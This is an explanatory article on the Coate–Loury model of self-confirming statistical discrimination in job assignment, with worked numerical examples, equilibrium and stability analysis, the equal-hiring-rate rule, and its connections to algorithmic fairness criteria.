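# The Coate–Loury model of hiring discrimination and its use in research on algorithmic fairness

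## The question the model answers and the ideas it builds on

The Coate–Loury model is a mathematical model of job assignment from labour economics. It describes how employers can come to treat two groups of workers differently, and hold accurate beliefs about each, even though the groups started out identical and no employer dislikes either. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury introduced it in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (*American Economic Review*, 1993). Computer scientists later used it to study algorithms that decide who gets a job, a loan or parole.

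Affirmative action policies are meant to bring more members of a disadvantaged group into good jobs. Before Coate and Loury's article, economists had mostly tried to measure how much these policies explained the rise in black Americans' earnings relative to white Americans' since the 1960s. Coate and Loury instead asked whether the gains could continue without the policy becoming permanent. Suppose employers rarely promote members of some group because they think few of them can do the better job. If affirmative action improves the employers' opinion of the group, the promotions will continue after the government ends the policy, but if that opinion stays the same or worsens, the gains will end with the policy.

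Advocates and critics of preferential policies disagree about what employers will learn from them. Advocates expect the policies to break down employers' negative views, because workers who never had the chance to show their ability now get it. Critics expect employers to meet the requirement by lowering their standards. Some workers promoted under the lower standards would then perform poorly, and employers would take this as confirmation of their negative views. Both predictions are reasonable, and both depend on how workers respond as well as on how employers do. A worker who sees a new opportunity may train harder to get it, or may decide that training is no longer necessary. Coate and Loury found that the policy is certain to end the stereotype under some conditions, but that under others, which they considered equally plausible, the stereotype survives or gets worse. Their judgement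 of plausibility is theoretical, since they did not measure how often either set of conditions holds.

### Discrimination from taste and from inference

Economists had two main explanations of why an employer would treat equally good workers unequally. One, proposed by Gary Becker in 1957, was that some employers dislike employing black workers and will give up money to avoid it. As Onuchic (2023) recounts in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, Becker's basic model leads to almost complete segregation, with the less prejudiced firms hiring only black workers and the more prejudiced firms only white ones, and real labour markets do not look like that. Kenneth Arrow raised the deeper objection that prejudice reduces an employer's profit, so in a competitive market unprejudiced firms should eventually drive out prejudiced ones and the wage gap should disappear.

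Later theorists showed that the taste explanation can hold when jobs are hard to find. In a 1995 model by Dan Black, workers search for one job at a time. If some employers turn black workers away, a black worker who refuses an offer is less likely to find another, and so accepts a lower wage. Even unprejudiced firms then offer black workers lower wages, and competition need not drive the prejudiced firms out.

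Coate and Loury point out in a footnote that if employers discriminate out of taste, regulation would have to continue until exposure or competition changed that taste. An employer who knows that a group is capable and still refuses to promote its members has nothing to learn from seeing them work well. Coate and Loury therefore confined their model to the other explanation, in which employers discriminate because of what they believe about a group.

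This is statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently by group because group membership helps in guessing a trait that nobody can observe directly. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, stress how little ill will it requires. The employer wants profit, cannot see who is productive, and uses the group's record instead. A college admissions officer, a doctor or a police officer can do the same. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, point out that the absence of hostility does not make the result any milder for the people affected.

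Some sociologists think both explanations miss a large part of the subject. Mario Small and Devah Pager argued in 2020 that economists overlook institutional discrimination, where unequal treatment comes from an organisation's rules or from people obeying the law, without prejudice or guesses about groups. That criticism also applies to the Coate–Loury model. It isolates one mechanism, so finding that mechanism absent from a workplace would not show that the workplace is free of discrimination.

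### Phelps and Arrow

Textbooks tend to cite Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) together as the founders of the statistical theory of discrimination. Their explanations are quite different, and the difference affects what a policy can achieve.

Phelps considered an employer who sees a test score that measures skill with some error. The sensible estimate mixes the individual's score with the average of the group:

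estimated skill = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Reliability here is the variance of skill divided by the sum of the variances of skill and test error. It is close to 1 for a precise test and close to 0 for one that is mostly noise. The less reliable the score, the more weight an employer gives the group average.

A worker in group B, the group that may face a stereotype, can then receive a lower estimate than a worker in group W with the same score for two reasons. First, group B may have a lower average. With a reliability of 0.8 and averages of 50 for W and 40 for B, a score of 70 leads to an estimate of 66 for the W worker and 64 for the B worker. Second, the test may be noisier for group B, which is the case most later work in Phelps's line took up. If both groups average 50 but the reliability is 0.8 for W and 0.5 for B, a score of 70 leads to an estimate of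 66 for W and 60 for B. A score of 30 leads to 34 for W and 40 for B, so the noise hurts strong B candidates and helps weak ones. If wages equal estimated skill, the two groups earn the same on average, so a noisier test is by itself a poor explanation of a wage gap.

A difference in test reliability better explains a gap in average pay when workers can choose how much to train. Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz (1983) added that choice. In the version that Fang and Moro present, training is proportional to the test's reliability, because workers have less reason to improve if the test barely detects the improvement. With the figures above, B workers would acquire five-eighths as much training as W workers, and their average pay would fall behind. The cause is still the test's lower reliability for B workers, which existed before anyone made a decision.

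Arrow's model does not need such a difference. He presented his paper at a Princeton conference in 1971, and Ashenfelter and Rees published the revised text in *Discrimination in labor markets*. In his model, employers can see a worker's race for free but must pay to find out whether the worker is skilled, and they already have a belief about how common skill is in each group. The rest follows by arithmetic, as a simplified version with invented numbers shows.

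Say that a skilled worker produces 100 for a firm and that testing one candidate costs 10. If half of a group's candidates are skilled, the firm runs two tests on average for every skilled worker it finds. That costs 20, and competition between firms drives the skilled wage to 80. If only a fifth are skilled, finding one takes five tests, and the wage is 50. Let unskilled work pay 30, and let the cost of training be spread evenly between 0 and 100 in both groups. Where employers expect half to be skilled, training raises a worker's pay by 50, and the half of the group with costs below 50 will train. Where employers expect a fifth, training raises pay by 20, and a fifth will train. The employers are right both times. (The lower belief is precarious in this example. A slightly gloomier employer would pay less, fewer workers would train, and the slide would end with nobody trained, which is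 also a belief that confirms itself.)

So with the same costs and test, either half or one-fifth of the same workers can end up skilled, depending on what employers expected. Economists call this a coordination failure because everyone involved could do better if expectations changed together, but no one gains by changing alone. An employer who concludes from the record that the second group has less natural ability is mistaken, even though the record is accurate.

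Fang and Moro point out that an unskilled worker who takes the skilled job in Arrow's model ends up with a wage of zero and would have been better off in unskilled work, so it is unclear why any unskilled worker would apply. The model also doesn't explain why employers come to have low expectations of one particular group. Like most theories of this kind, it explains why an inequality persists but relies on history to explain how it began.

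A policy-maker who accepts Phelps's account has to fix something other than employers' beliefs, such as a bad test or unequal schooling. On Arrow's account, a temporary rule might be enough, because employers and workers may be stuck in the worse of two self-confirming situations. Once the rule had moved them to the better one, it could lapse without any loss. This possibility made Arrow's theory the natural starting point for Coate and Loury.

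### What Coate and Loury changed

In Arrow's model, minority workers receive lower pay for the same work. Coate and Loury thought this an odd basis for a study of affirmative action in the 1990s, because unequal pay for the same job flagrantly violates American equal-employment law and is fairly easy to detect. Discrimination in job assignment is subtler, and affirmative action tries to influence who gets the better job. Coate and Loury therefore assumed that all workers in a given job earn the same, regardless of group, and that employers can discriminate only in assigning jobs.

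The self-fulfilling loop still occurs after this change. Employers see a worker's group and a noisy signal of whether he is qualified for the better job, which requires an earlier investment in skill. They require a higher signal from members of a group they doubt. Those workers are then less likely to get the better job and so less likely to benefit from investing. Fewer of them invest, which confirms the employers' doubt. The change makes the model less realistic about pay, because wages are set outside the model. An employer with doubts cannot offer a lower wage, and a new policy cannot change wages.

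Coate and Loury define "affirmative action", a term that covers many programmes, as a requirement that employers give the better job to the same share of each group. "Equal-rate rule" is a more exact name. Real programmes were vaguer, and American firms were often unsure what compliance required, but most programmes required in some form that the numbers of women and minorities in each position be comparable to their numbers among the potential candidates. The equal-rate rule leaves employers free to choose how to reach equal rates, which matters because one way is to hold the group they doubt to a lower standard.

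### The same decision in the vocabulary of machine learning

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study a similar decision, in which a rule uses data about a person to accept or reject them. They compare the rule's results across groups. The counts below describe an imaginary rule applied to 100 applicants from each group.

| Applicants | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| W, qualified | 40 | 10 | 50 |
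| W, unqualified | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| B, qualified | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| B, unqualified | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people the rule accepts. It is 40 out of 50 for W and 16 out of 20 for B, or 80 per cent in both groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people the rule accepts, which is 20 per cent in both groups. Equalized odds, which Patty and Penn call error-rate balance, requires a rule to have the same TPR and the same FPR in every group, so this rule satisfies it.

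Demographic parity requires the rule to accept the same share of each group, whether or not its members are qualified. It is the same as Coate and Loury's equal-rate rule. The imaginary rule fails this test because it accepts 50 per cent of W and 32 per cent of B. Demographic parity is easy to check, but its weakness is that a lottery would satisfy it.

Calibration applies to scores rather than decisions. A system's estimates of the probability that a person is qualified are calibrated if, in each group, 70 per cent of the people who receive a score of 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for every other score. The corresponding rule for yes-or-no decisions is predictive parity, which requires accepted people from each group to be equally likely to be qualified. In the table, 80 per cent of the accepted W applicants are qualified but only 50 per cent of the accepted B applicants are, so predictive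 parity fails too.

These distinctions came to public notice in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) recounts the dispute. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool's false positive and false negative rates differed between black and white defendants, and Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both could be right, because a rule generally cannot have equal error rates across groups and also satisfy predictive parity when the groups reoffend at different rates.

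The standard people prefer often depends on their role in hiring. A qualified applicant cares most about the TPR, the chance that a qualified person is hired, while an employer cares more about the share of hires who can do the work. Someone deciding whether to train looks at the gap between the TPR and the false positive rate, which is how much training improves the chance of being hired. In the table, training raises that chance from 20 to 80 per cent in either group.

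Most of the fairness literature leaves out that last person. The table starts with 50 qualified W applicants and 20 qualified B applicants, and every criterion above treats those totals as fixed. Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, explained why this matters for hiring. A firm can treat applicants with equal investments equally and still preserve a large gap between groups, because the investments are "choices rather than givens", and workers make them with the firm's behaviour in mind. Jung and colleagues complained in 2020 that the field "almost exclusively assumes" that the decision rule has no effect on what people are like, and they listed Coate and Loury among the economists who had not assumed this. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, still describe much of the field as holding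 behaviour fixed.

An audit that makes this assumption can miss the kind of discrimination Arrow described. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) gives an example of an openly discriminatory rule that neither error-rate balance nor predictive parity exposes as unfair, and another in which such a rule is perfectly accurate about the group it discriminates against. In an extreme case, a firm rejects everyone in a group, they all stop training as a result, and the firm never makes a mistake about them. Fairness constraints on algorithms may also weaken a disadvantaged group's reason to acquire skills. *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (2021) lists this as a possible consequence, citing Coate and Loury's finding that a quota may have the same effect.

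## Setting up the model and finding its equilibria

Coate and Loury's model has a large number of identical employers and a larger population of workers. Every employer has two kinds of job. Anyone can do the ordinary job, but only a qualified worker does the better job well, and an employer's only decision is which of the two to give each worker. The better job may be a post the worker gets on arrival or a promotion after some time in an entry-level job. The mathematics is the same. Events happen in this order:

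1. Each worker belongs to group B or group W and faces a personal cost c of becoming qualified. Costs vary from worker to worker, but their distribution is the same in both groups. G(c) is the share of workers whose cost is c or less.
2. Workers decide whether to pay the cost.
3. Chance matches workers with employers.
4. The employer sees each worker's group and a signal θ between 0 and 1, but not whether the worker is qualified.
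5. The employer assigns the jobs, and both sides receive their payoffs.

The investment could be effort at school, or what Coate and Loury call life skills, such as good manners and work habits. The signal could come from a test, an interview or observation on the job. Workers invest before they know which employer they will meet, so their decision depends on how employers in general treat their group.

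A worker gains ω from getting the better job, whether qualified or not, so every worker wants it. An employer gains x_q by putting a qualified worker in the better job and loses x_u by putting an unqualified one there. These two payoffs affect the employer's decision only through their ratio, r = x_q/x_u. The ordinary job gives both sides a payoff of zero, and all payoffs include the fixed wages. When employers believe B workers are less likely than W workers to be qualified, they earn more from the average W worker than from the average B worker. They would then prefer not to hire B workers, but Coate and Loury in effect assume that fair-hiring laws stop them.

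### How employers set the standard

Let F_q(θ) be the probability that a qualified worker's signal is θ or lower, and F_u(θ) the same probability for an unqualified worker. The corresponding densities, f_q and f_u, measure how common each signal is among the two kinds of worker. All of these are the same for B and W, so the test is equally reliable for both groups, unlike the noisier test in Phelps's line of work. The likelihood ratio

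φ(θ) = f_u(θ) / f_q(θ)

measures how much more common a signal is among unqualified workers than among qualified ones. Coate and Loury assume that φ never rises as θ rises, so a higher signal is never worse news about a worker. Fang and Moro note that this costs nothing in generality, since one can always relabel the signals in order of how favourable they are. (Their survey uses the ratio the other way up, which reverses the inequalities.)

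The following numerical example is invented for illustration and is not Coate and Loury's. Let f_q = 2θ and f_u = 2(1 − θ), so that φ(θ) = (1 − θ)/θ. Qualified workers then tend to get higher signals than unqualified workers, but either type can get any signal between 0 and 1. A signal of 0.7 has a density of 1.4 among qualified workers and 0.6 among unqualified ones.

The employer starts with a belief π, the share of the worker's group that the employer expects to be qualified, and combines it with the signal by Bayes' rule:

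probability that the worker is qualified = πf_q(θ) / [πf_q(θ) + (1 − π)f_u(θ)]

The numerator counts the qualified members of the group who get this signal, and the denominator counts everyone in the group who gets it. If employers believe that half the group is qualified, a worker with a signal of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of being qualified. If they believe that 15 per cent of the group is qualified, a worker with the same signal has a 29 per cent chance.

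An employer gives a worker the better job if the expected gain at least covers the expected loss, which means that the probability of being qualified times x_q must be no smaller than the probability of being unqualified times x_u. After substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging, the condition becomes

r ≥ [(1 − π)/π] φ(θ)

The right-hand side is the odds that the worker is unqualified. The fraction (1 − π)/π is what those odds were before the employer saw the signal, and φ(θ) adjusts them for the signal. The left-hand side is the worst odds at which the employer will still take the chance. Since φ does not rise with θ, a worker who clears this hurdle would also clear it with any higher signal. The employer's best policy is therefore a cut-off:

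s*(π) = the lowest θ for which r ≥ [(1 − π)/π] φ(θ)

The standard is the lowest signal that satisfies the employer's condition for assigning a worker to the better job. If every signal satisfies the condition, everyone in the group gets that job, and if no signal does, nobody gets it.

A higher belief π reduces (1 − π)/π and so lowers the standard. In the example, let r = 1, so that a good appointment earns the employer as much as a bad one loses. The condition then simplifies to θ ≥ 1 − π, so the standard is s* = 1 − π. Employers set a standard of 0.5 for a group they think is 50 per cent qualified and 0.85 for one they think is 15 per cent qualified. A worker with a signal of 0.7 would get the better job only as a member of the first group.

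### How workers respond

A worker who faces the standard s gets the better job with probability 1 − F_q(s) if qualified and 1 − F_u(s) if not. (In machine-learning terms these are the TPR and the FPR.) Training is worth the difference between these two chances, multiplied by the value of the job:

β(s) = ω[F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

A worker trains if his cost c is at most the investment incentive β(s), so the share of the group that becomes qualified is G(β(s)).

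The incentive is zero at both ends of the scale, because with a standard of 0 everyone gets the better job, trained or not, and with a standard of 1 nobody does. In between, the incentive rises to a single peak and then falls. To see where the peak lies, suppose employers raise the standard slightly. Workers whose signals were just above the old standard lose the better job. If such signals are more common among unqualified workers, the change lowers their chance of getting the job by more than it lowers qualified workers' chance, so training becomes more valuable. If such signals are more common among qualified workers, training becomes less valuable. The peak is therefore at the signal for which φ = 1, which is equally common among qualified and unqualified workers.

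In the example, F_q(s) = s² and F_u(s) = 2s − s². With ω = 1, the incentive to train is β(s) = 2s(1 − s), which peaks at 0.5 when the standard s is 0.5. Workers' costs are spread evenly between 0.15 and 0.85. No one trains if the incentive is below 0.15, and above that level the share who train is (β − 0.15)/0.70.

### Solving for self-confirming beliefs

Employers' beliefs determine the standard, the standard determines the incentive, and the incentive determines how many workers train. A belief is self-confirming if this chain leads back to the number it started from:

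π = G(β(s*(π)))

An equilibrium is a pair of beliefs, one about each group, that each solve this equation. The two groups have the same costs and take the same test, so they share the same equation. If it has only one solution, employers must hold the same belief about B and W. If it has several, employers can hold a low belief about B and a high one about W, which is a discriminatory equilibrium.

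Coate and Loury solve the equation with a diagram, with the standard on the horizontal axis and the share qualified on the vertical axis. The employers' curve shows the standard they set for each belief. It slopes down because employers set a lower standard for a group when they believe more of its workers are qualified. The workers' curve shows the share who train at each standard and is hump-shaped, like the incentive to train. The curves meet at the self-confirming beliefs.

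In the example, substituting s* = 1 − π into the incentive gives β = 2π(1 − π). When some workers train, the equation is

π = [2π(1 − π) − 0.15] / 0.70, or 2π² − 1.3π + 0.15 = 0

Two solutions are 0.15 and 0.50. The belief that nobody is qualified is a third, because it leads to a standard of 1, which makes training pointless.

| Belief π | Standard | Chance of better job if qualified | Chance if unqualified | Incentive to train | Share who train |
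|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 27.75% | 2.25% | 0.255 | 15% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% | 25% | 0.500 | 50% |

Suppose W is at the equilibrium where half of workers train (0.50) and B is at the one where none do (0). Half of W's workers get the better job, and none of B's do. The lowest training cost is 0.15 in both groups, and if B workers faced W's standard, half of them would train too.

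Coate and Loury's Proposition 1 gives general conditions for several solutions. It assumes that φ is continuous, strictly decreasing and above zero over the whole range from 0 to 1, and that G is continuous with G(0) = 0, so that essentially no one can become qualified for free. If at some standard s strictly between 0 and 1

G(β(s)) > φ(s) / [r + φ(s)]

then the equation has at least two solutions above zero. The right-hand side is the height of the employers' curve, and the left-hand side is the height of the workers' curve. The proof needs only the shapes of the two curves. At very low and very high standards hardly anyone trains, so the workers' curve lies below the employers' curve at both ends. If it rises above the employers' curve anywhere in the middle, it has to cross on the way up and again on the way down. The zero solution comes in addition to these.

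The worked example does not meet all of these conditions, because φ(θ) = (1 − θ)/θ grows without limit as θ approaches 0 and equals zero when θ is 1. Its solutions therefore depend on the direct substitution above. The crossing argument still describes the example, though. At a standard of 0.7, the workers' curve is at about 0.39, above the employers' curve at 0.30.

The condition in Proposition 1 holds whenever r or ω is large enough, but it need not hold in a particular labour market. If ω in the example falls from 1 to 0.8, zero becomes the only solution, so employers treat the groups alike and assign no one to the better job.

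Fang and Moro show that it is easy to build cases with several solutions. The theorist chooses a standard, works out the belief that would lead employers to set it and the incentive it would give workers, and then picks a cost distribution in which the share of workers with costs below that incentive matches the belief. Repeating the procedure adds further solutions. This freedom helps prove that discrimination of this kind is possible, but it also lets the model fit many different pairs of skill rates. A good fit to a gap between two groups would therefore be weak evidence that this mechanism caused the gap.

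Fang and Moro trace the multiple solutions to an externality, meaning an effect on other people that the person deciding has no reason to consider. A worker who trains improves his own signal, but he also slightly raises the share of his group that is qualified, and with it employers' estimate of every other member. He bears the whole cost of training but receives only part of the benefit. A worker who trains therefore faces an easier standard if many others in his group also train, but if few do, he may lose the job even though he is qualified and has a good signal.

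### Which beliefs last

Employers will sometimes misjudge a group slightly, and it matters whether the error corrects itself or grows. Coate and Loury use a simple adjustment process to find out. Employers begin with some belief and set the standard that suits it. Workers respond to that standard, and employers adopt the resulting share of qualified workers as their next belief:

next belief = G(β(s*(current belief)))

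A self-confirming belief is locally stable if the process returns to it from any nearby starting point. The results below are for the example, with employers starting from almost the same belief about two groups, 0.14 for one and 0.16 for the other.

| Round | Belief, starting at 0.14 | Standard | Belief, starting at 0.16 | Standard |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.140 | 0.860 | 0.160 | 0.840 |
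| 1 | 0.130 | 0.870 | 0.170 | 0.830 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.892 | 0.188 | 0.812 |
| 3 | 0.062 | 0.938 | 0.222 | 0.778 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.280 | 0.720 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.362 | 0.638 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.445 | 0.555 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.509 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The belief of 0.15 is a tipping point, where a belief stays put only if it is exactly 0.15. If it starts slightly above or below, its distance from 0.15 roughly doubles in each of the first few rounds. A group that starts just below 0.15 ends with no qualified workers, because by the fourth round the incentive has dropped below the lowest training cost. If the group starts just above 0.15, half its workers end up qualified. The beliefs 0 and 0.50 are both stable.

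The diagram also shows which beliefs are stable. A belief is stable only if the employers' curve is steeper than the workers' curve where the two cross. In the example, the employers' curve has a slope of −1 everywhere. The workers' curve has a slope of −2 at the standard of 0.85, so a small error there grows. It is flat at the standards of 0.5 and 1, so small errors around those points die out.

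Any starting belief above 0.85 also falls to zero in this example, because a very easy standard leaves workers as little reason to train as a very hard one. If employers start by believing that 90 per cent of a group is qualified, they set a standard of 0.10. Most unqualified workers pass at that standard, so the incentive to train is only 0.18 and about 4 per cent of the group trains. From there the belief falls to zero.

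Coate and Loury consider an unstable belief an unlikely basis for lasting discrimination, since a small mistake by employers would end it. That leaves one lasting form of discrimination in the example, in which the belief is 0.50 for W and 0 for B. Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, the zero belief is always stable, but a second stable belief requires somewhat stronger assumptions. One reason is that on the rising side of the hump, a better opinion of the group lowers the standard and reduces training, so beliefs can swing back and forth around the solution without settling.

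The complete exclusion of B results from the chosen numbers. In *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, Kim and Loury (2018) present a version in which both groups can have some qualified workers and both beliefs are stable. Their test has three possible results. Only qualified workers can pass outright and only unqualified workers can fail outright, but either may get an unclear result. Employers give workers with unclear results the benefit of the doubt if they believe a large enough share of the group is qualified.

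In an invented example, suppose half of qualified workers pass the test and half get an unclear result, while 20 per cent of unqualified workers get an unclear result and the rest fail. Let ω be 1, and let a bad appointment cost the employer four times what a good one earns. The employer then gains from giving the better job to workers with unclear results only if at least 62 per cent of their group is qualified. If it does so, training raises a worker's chance of the better job from 20 to 100 per cent and is worth 0.8. If it does not, training raises the chance from zero to 50 per cent and is worth 0.5. Suppose a fifth of workers can train very cheaply, three-fifths can train at a cost of 0.7, and a fifth can never train. The group ends up 80 per cent qualified in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. Both shares are far enough from 62 per cent that a small error in the employer's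 estimate would not change its decision.

### Whether a change of expectations would be enough

Kim and Loury warn that the static model gives the false impression that a bad equilibrium is as fragile as a "bubble", which could burst whenever expectations change. In the three-result example, if all B workers began to expect the benefit of the doubt, 80 per cent of them would train, and employers would then be right to give it to them.

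The process is slower in their dynamic model because workers train only once, at the start of their careers, and young workers replace them gradually. Employers cannot see workers' ages, so they judge a newly trained worker partly by the training decisions of group members who entered decades earlier. When deciding whether to train, newcomers consider how long it will be before employers change their treatment of the group.

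Applying Kim and Loury's equations to the invented figures shows how this can trap a group. Suppose 5 per cent of workers leave each year, workers discount future benefits by 5 per cent a year, and the yearly payoffs are scaled so that training is still worth 0.5 or 0.8 over a whole career. Even if every newcomer who could train did so, B's qualified share would take about 24 years to rise from 20 to 62 per cent. A newcomer with a training cost of 0.7 will train only if the change is no more than about four years away. Those workers therefore do not train, and the group stays where it is even if all its members agree to be optimistic.

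Kim and Loury call this range a "reputation trap". With these figures it extends to about 57 per cent. Between 57 and 62 per cent, a group can recover or decline, depending on which outcome its members expect. The trap is wider if workers care less about the distant future. This result matters for policy because it implies that raising a group's expectations is not always enough for the group to recover. The width of the trap in any real labour market depends on quantities that the theory does not specify.

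Chance can also move a market between equilibria. In a preliminary draft of *The Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, Blume (2004) simplified Coate and Loury's model and made the number of workers finite, so that the share of skilled workers among those hired varies by luck. If employers judge only by recent hires, a run of good or bad luck occasionally moves the market from one equilibrium to the other. In the published version (Blume, 2006), the market in the long run is mostly near only one of the equilibria, wherever it began. Blume admits that it is hard to know how long the long run is, and the waiting time between moves grows with the size of the market. The draft also considers employers who give all of the past equal weight. Their market eventually settles in one equilibrium for good, and if the market is large, this is almost certainly the one it started near.

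### Why no single employer can end the stereotype

Both employers and workers would be better off at a higher self-confirming belief. Employers set a lower standard there, so every worker has at least as good a chance of the better job, whether or not he trains. Employers also choose from a more qualified group and make fewer costly mistakes. In the worked example, an employer's average profit per worker, in units of x_u, is π², which is 0.25 at the belief of 0.50 and 0 at the belief of 0. An untrained worker has a 25 per cent chance of the better job at the first belief and no chance at the second. The comparison covers only self-confirming beliefs. Employers cannot make a group more skilled just by raising their belief about it, as the starting belief of 0.90 showed.

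W workers would lose nothing if B workers moved to the better equilibrium. Onuchic notes that the two groups do not interact in this model, so their interests do not conflict, and Fang and Moro remark that they could live on separate islands. This lack of conflict comes from the model's assumptions and would be a poor guide to a workplace with a fixed number of good jobs. Within the model, though, it makes it more puzzling that the stereotype persists, because no one benefits from it.

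As in Arrow's model, employers can be right about the skill gap and still mistake it for a difference in ability. They observe only how many B workers train at the standard B workers now face. This is a single point on the workers' curve, and it does not show how many would train at another standard. Coate and Loury think that this mistake is an important part of how stereotypes work in practice. Someone with a fixed idea about a group, and evidence to support it, may be unwilling to consider that his own behaviour helped produce the evidence.

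Correcting the mistake would not end the discrimination. The lecture notes *Alternative models of discrimination* show this with an example of firms hiring engineers. A firm earns $100,000 from a qualified engineer and loses $100,000 on an unqualified one, so it hires anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. Every qualified applicant passes its test, and so does a third of the unqualified. Firms believe that at most a fifth of black applicants are qualified. A black applicant who passes then has at most a three-in-seven chance of being qualified, so firms turn him down. Black workers who know this do not pay for training, so those who later pass the test are unqualified and pass by luck. An employer who understood all this and was certain that black and white workers are born equally capable would still lose money by hiring the black applicants who pass, because the other firms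 have given them no reason to train.

The same thing happens in the worked example when B is at zero. An employer who starts holding B workers to W's standard of 0.5 will give the better job to a quarter of those it meets, none of them qualified, and lose money on every one. B workers do not know which employer they will meet, so the change hardly affects their decisions. If 1 per cent of employers made the change, the incentive to train would rise from zero to 0.005, which is too little to cover even the cheapest training, at 0.15.

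More than 30 per cent of employers would have to adopt the standard of 0.5 to raise the incentive above 0.15. A few B workers would then train, the remaining employers would notice and ease their own standards a little, and more workers would train. If the first employers kept to 0.5 throughout, half of B workers would end up qualified. The employers who moved first would bear the early losses, while those who waited would gain from the improvement without bearing any.

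Blume's draft has a similar threshold. Some firms value skilled workers so highly that they hire regardless of their beliefs about the group. The bad equilibrium disappears once a worker's chance of meeting such a firm exceeds the cost of training divided by the wage. Below that threshold, adding a few of these firms can make the bad equilibrium more durable if employers judge by recent hires. This is because more untrained workers get jobs, and a larger sample of them makes it less likely that a lucky run will change employers' minds.

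Coate and Loury's conclusion about the lone employer depends on the random matching of workers and employers. They point out that workers acquire some of the skills needed for promotion after they join a firm, such as learning how it does things and getting on with colleagues. In that case the firm's own standard influences its workers' effort, and an employer who understood this would experiment with different standards to test its beliefs. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) concludes that an employer with enough power over the whole market would have "both ability and motive" to steer the market towards equality.

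Competition among small employers might also help end the stereotype if employers began with different beliefs and workers could choose whom to work for. Coate and Loury left that possibility open. In their model, all employers hold the same beliefs because they draw on the same pool of workers. Under those conditions, the stereotype ends only if employers act together or a government intervenes. The intervention Coate and Loury examined was the equal-rate rule.

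## Testing a rule of equal hiring rates

The equal-rate rule resembles policies that governments have tried. Fang and Moro describe a federal plan for Philadelphia in the late 1960s that required building contractors to submit schedules of how many minority workers they would hire. The eventual goal was for black workers' share of each trade to match their 30 per cent share of the area's workforce. Supporters of such measures have usually defended them as temporary. In a 1978 case on university admissions, Justice Harry Blackmun hoped that American society would no longer need racial preferences "within a decade at most". Twenty-five years later, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor expected them to be unnecessary in another 25 years.

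In the Coate–Loury model, whether a temporary rule is enough depends on what it does to employers' beliefs about group B.

### What the rule changes for employers

Workers make the same decision as before. If their group faces the standard s, the share G(β(s)) trains. Employers, however, can no longer choose the two groups' standards separately. If they believe that a share π of a group is qualified and set the standard s, they expect to give the better job to a share

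h(s, π) = π[1 − F_q(s)] + (1 − π)[1 − F_u(s)]

of that group, and to earn an average profit per worker of

P(s, π) = π[1 − F_q(s)]x_q − (1 − π)[1 − F_u(s)]x_u

Without the rule, an employer maximizes P for each group on its own, which leads to the standard s*(π). Under the rule, it chooses s_b for group B and s_w for group W to

maximize (1 − λ)P(s_b, π_b) + λP(s_w, π_w)

subject to h(s_b, π_b) = h(s_w, π_w)

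where λ is W's share of the population. The rule does not say what the common rate should be. An employer can comply by promoting more B workers, fewer W workers, or some of each. Coate and Loury leave out inspections and fines, and simply require employers to set standards that they expect to satisfy the rule on average.

In an equilibrium under the rule, the standards solve the employer's problem given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct given how workers respond, so that π = G(β(s)) in each group.

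Under the rule, every self-confirming belief from the original model is still an equilibrium if employers hold it about both groups. Employers would then set the same standard for both groups and hire them at the same rate, even if the rule were lifted. If these are the only equilibria, the rule will end the stereotype once the market settles. But the rule may also create equilibria in which employers hire the two groups at the same rate and still believe, correctly, that B is less qualified.

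### When the rule must equalize beliefs

Coate and Loury look for such equilibria by working out how many people an employer hires at each standard once workers have responded to it:

ρ(s) = h(s, G(β(s)))

Proposition 2 states that if ρ falls continually as the standard rises from 0 to 1, employers hold the same belief about both groups in every equilibrium under the rule. In equilibrium, employers' beliefs are correct, so they hire a share ρ(s_b) of B and ρ(s_w) of W, and the rule makes these shares equal. Since ρ is always decreasing, equal hiring rates require equal standards, so s_b = s_w. Workers who face the same standard train at the same rate, so π_b = π_w.

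Raising the hiring standard can lead employers to hire more people. Employers hire everyone at a standard of 0 and no one at a standard of 1. Between these extremes, raising the standard excludes some workers who would have cleared the old one, but it also changes how many workers train, and trained workers are more likely to clear any given standard. Above the standard at which the incentive to train peaks, a further increase discourages training, so hiring falls for both reasons. Below the peak, an increase encourages training, and hiring rises if enough workers respond. An easy standard for B and a harder one for W could therefore lead to equal hiring rates but unequal skills.

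Substituting the definition of β gives

ρ(s) = 1 − F_u(s) + G(β(s))β(s)/ω

Differentiating this shows that ρ falls at a standard below the peak exactly when

φ(s)/[φ(s) − 1] > η(β(s)), where η(c) = d[cG(c)]/dc

The left-hand side is large when φ is close to 1, meaning that a signal at the cut-off is weak evidence of whether a worker has trained. The right-hand side is large when many workers have training costs close to the current incentive, because a small change in the standard then changes whether many of them train.

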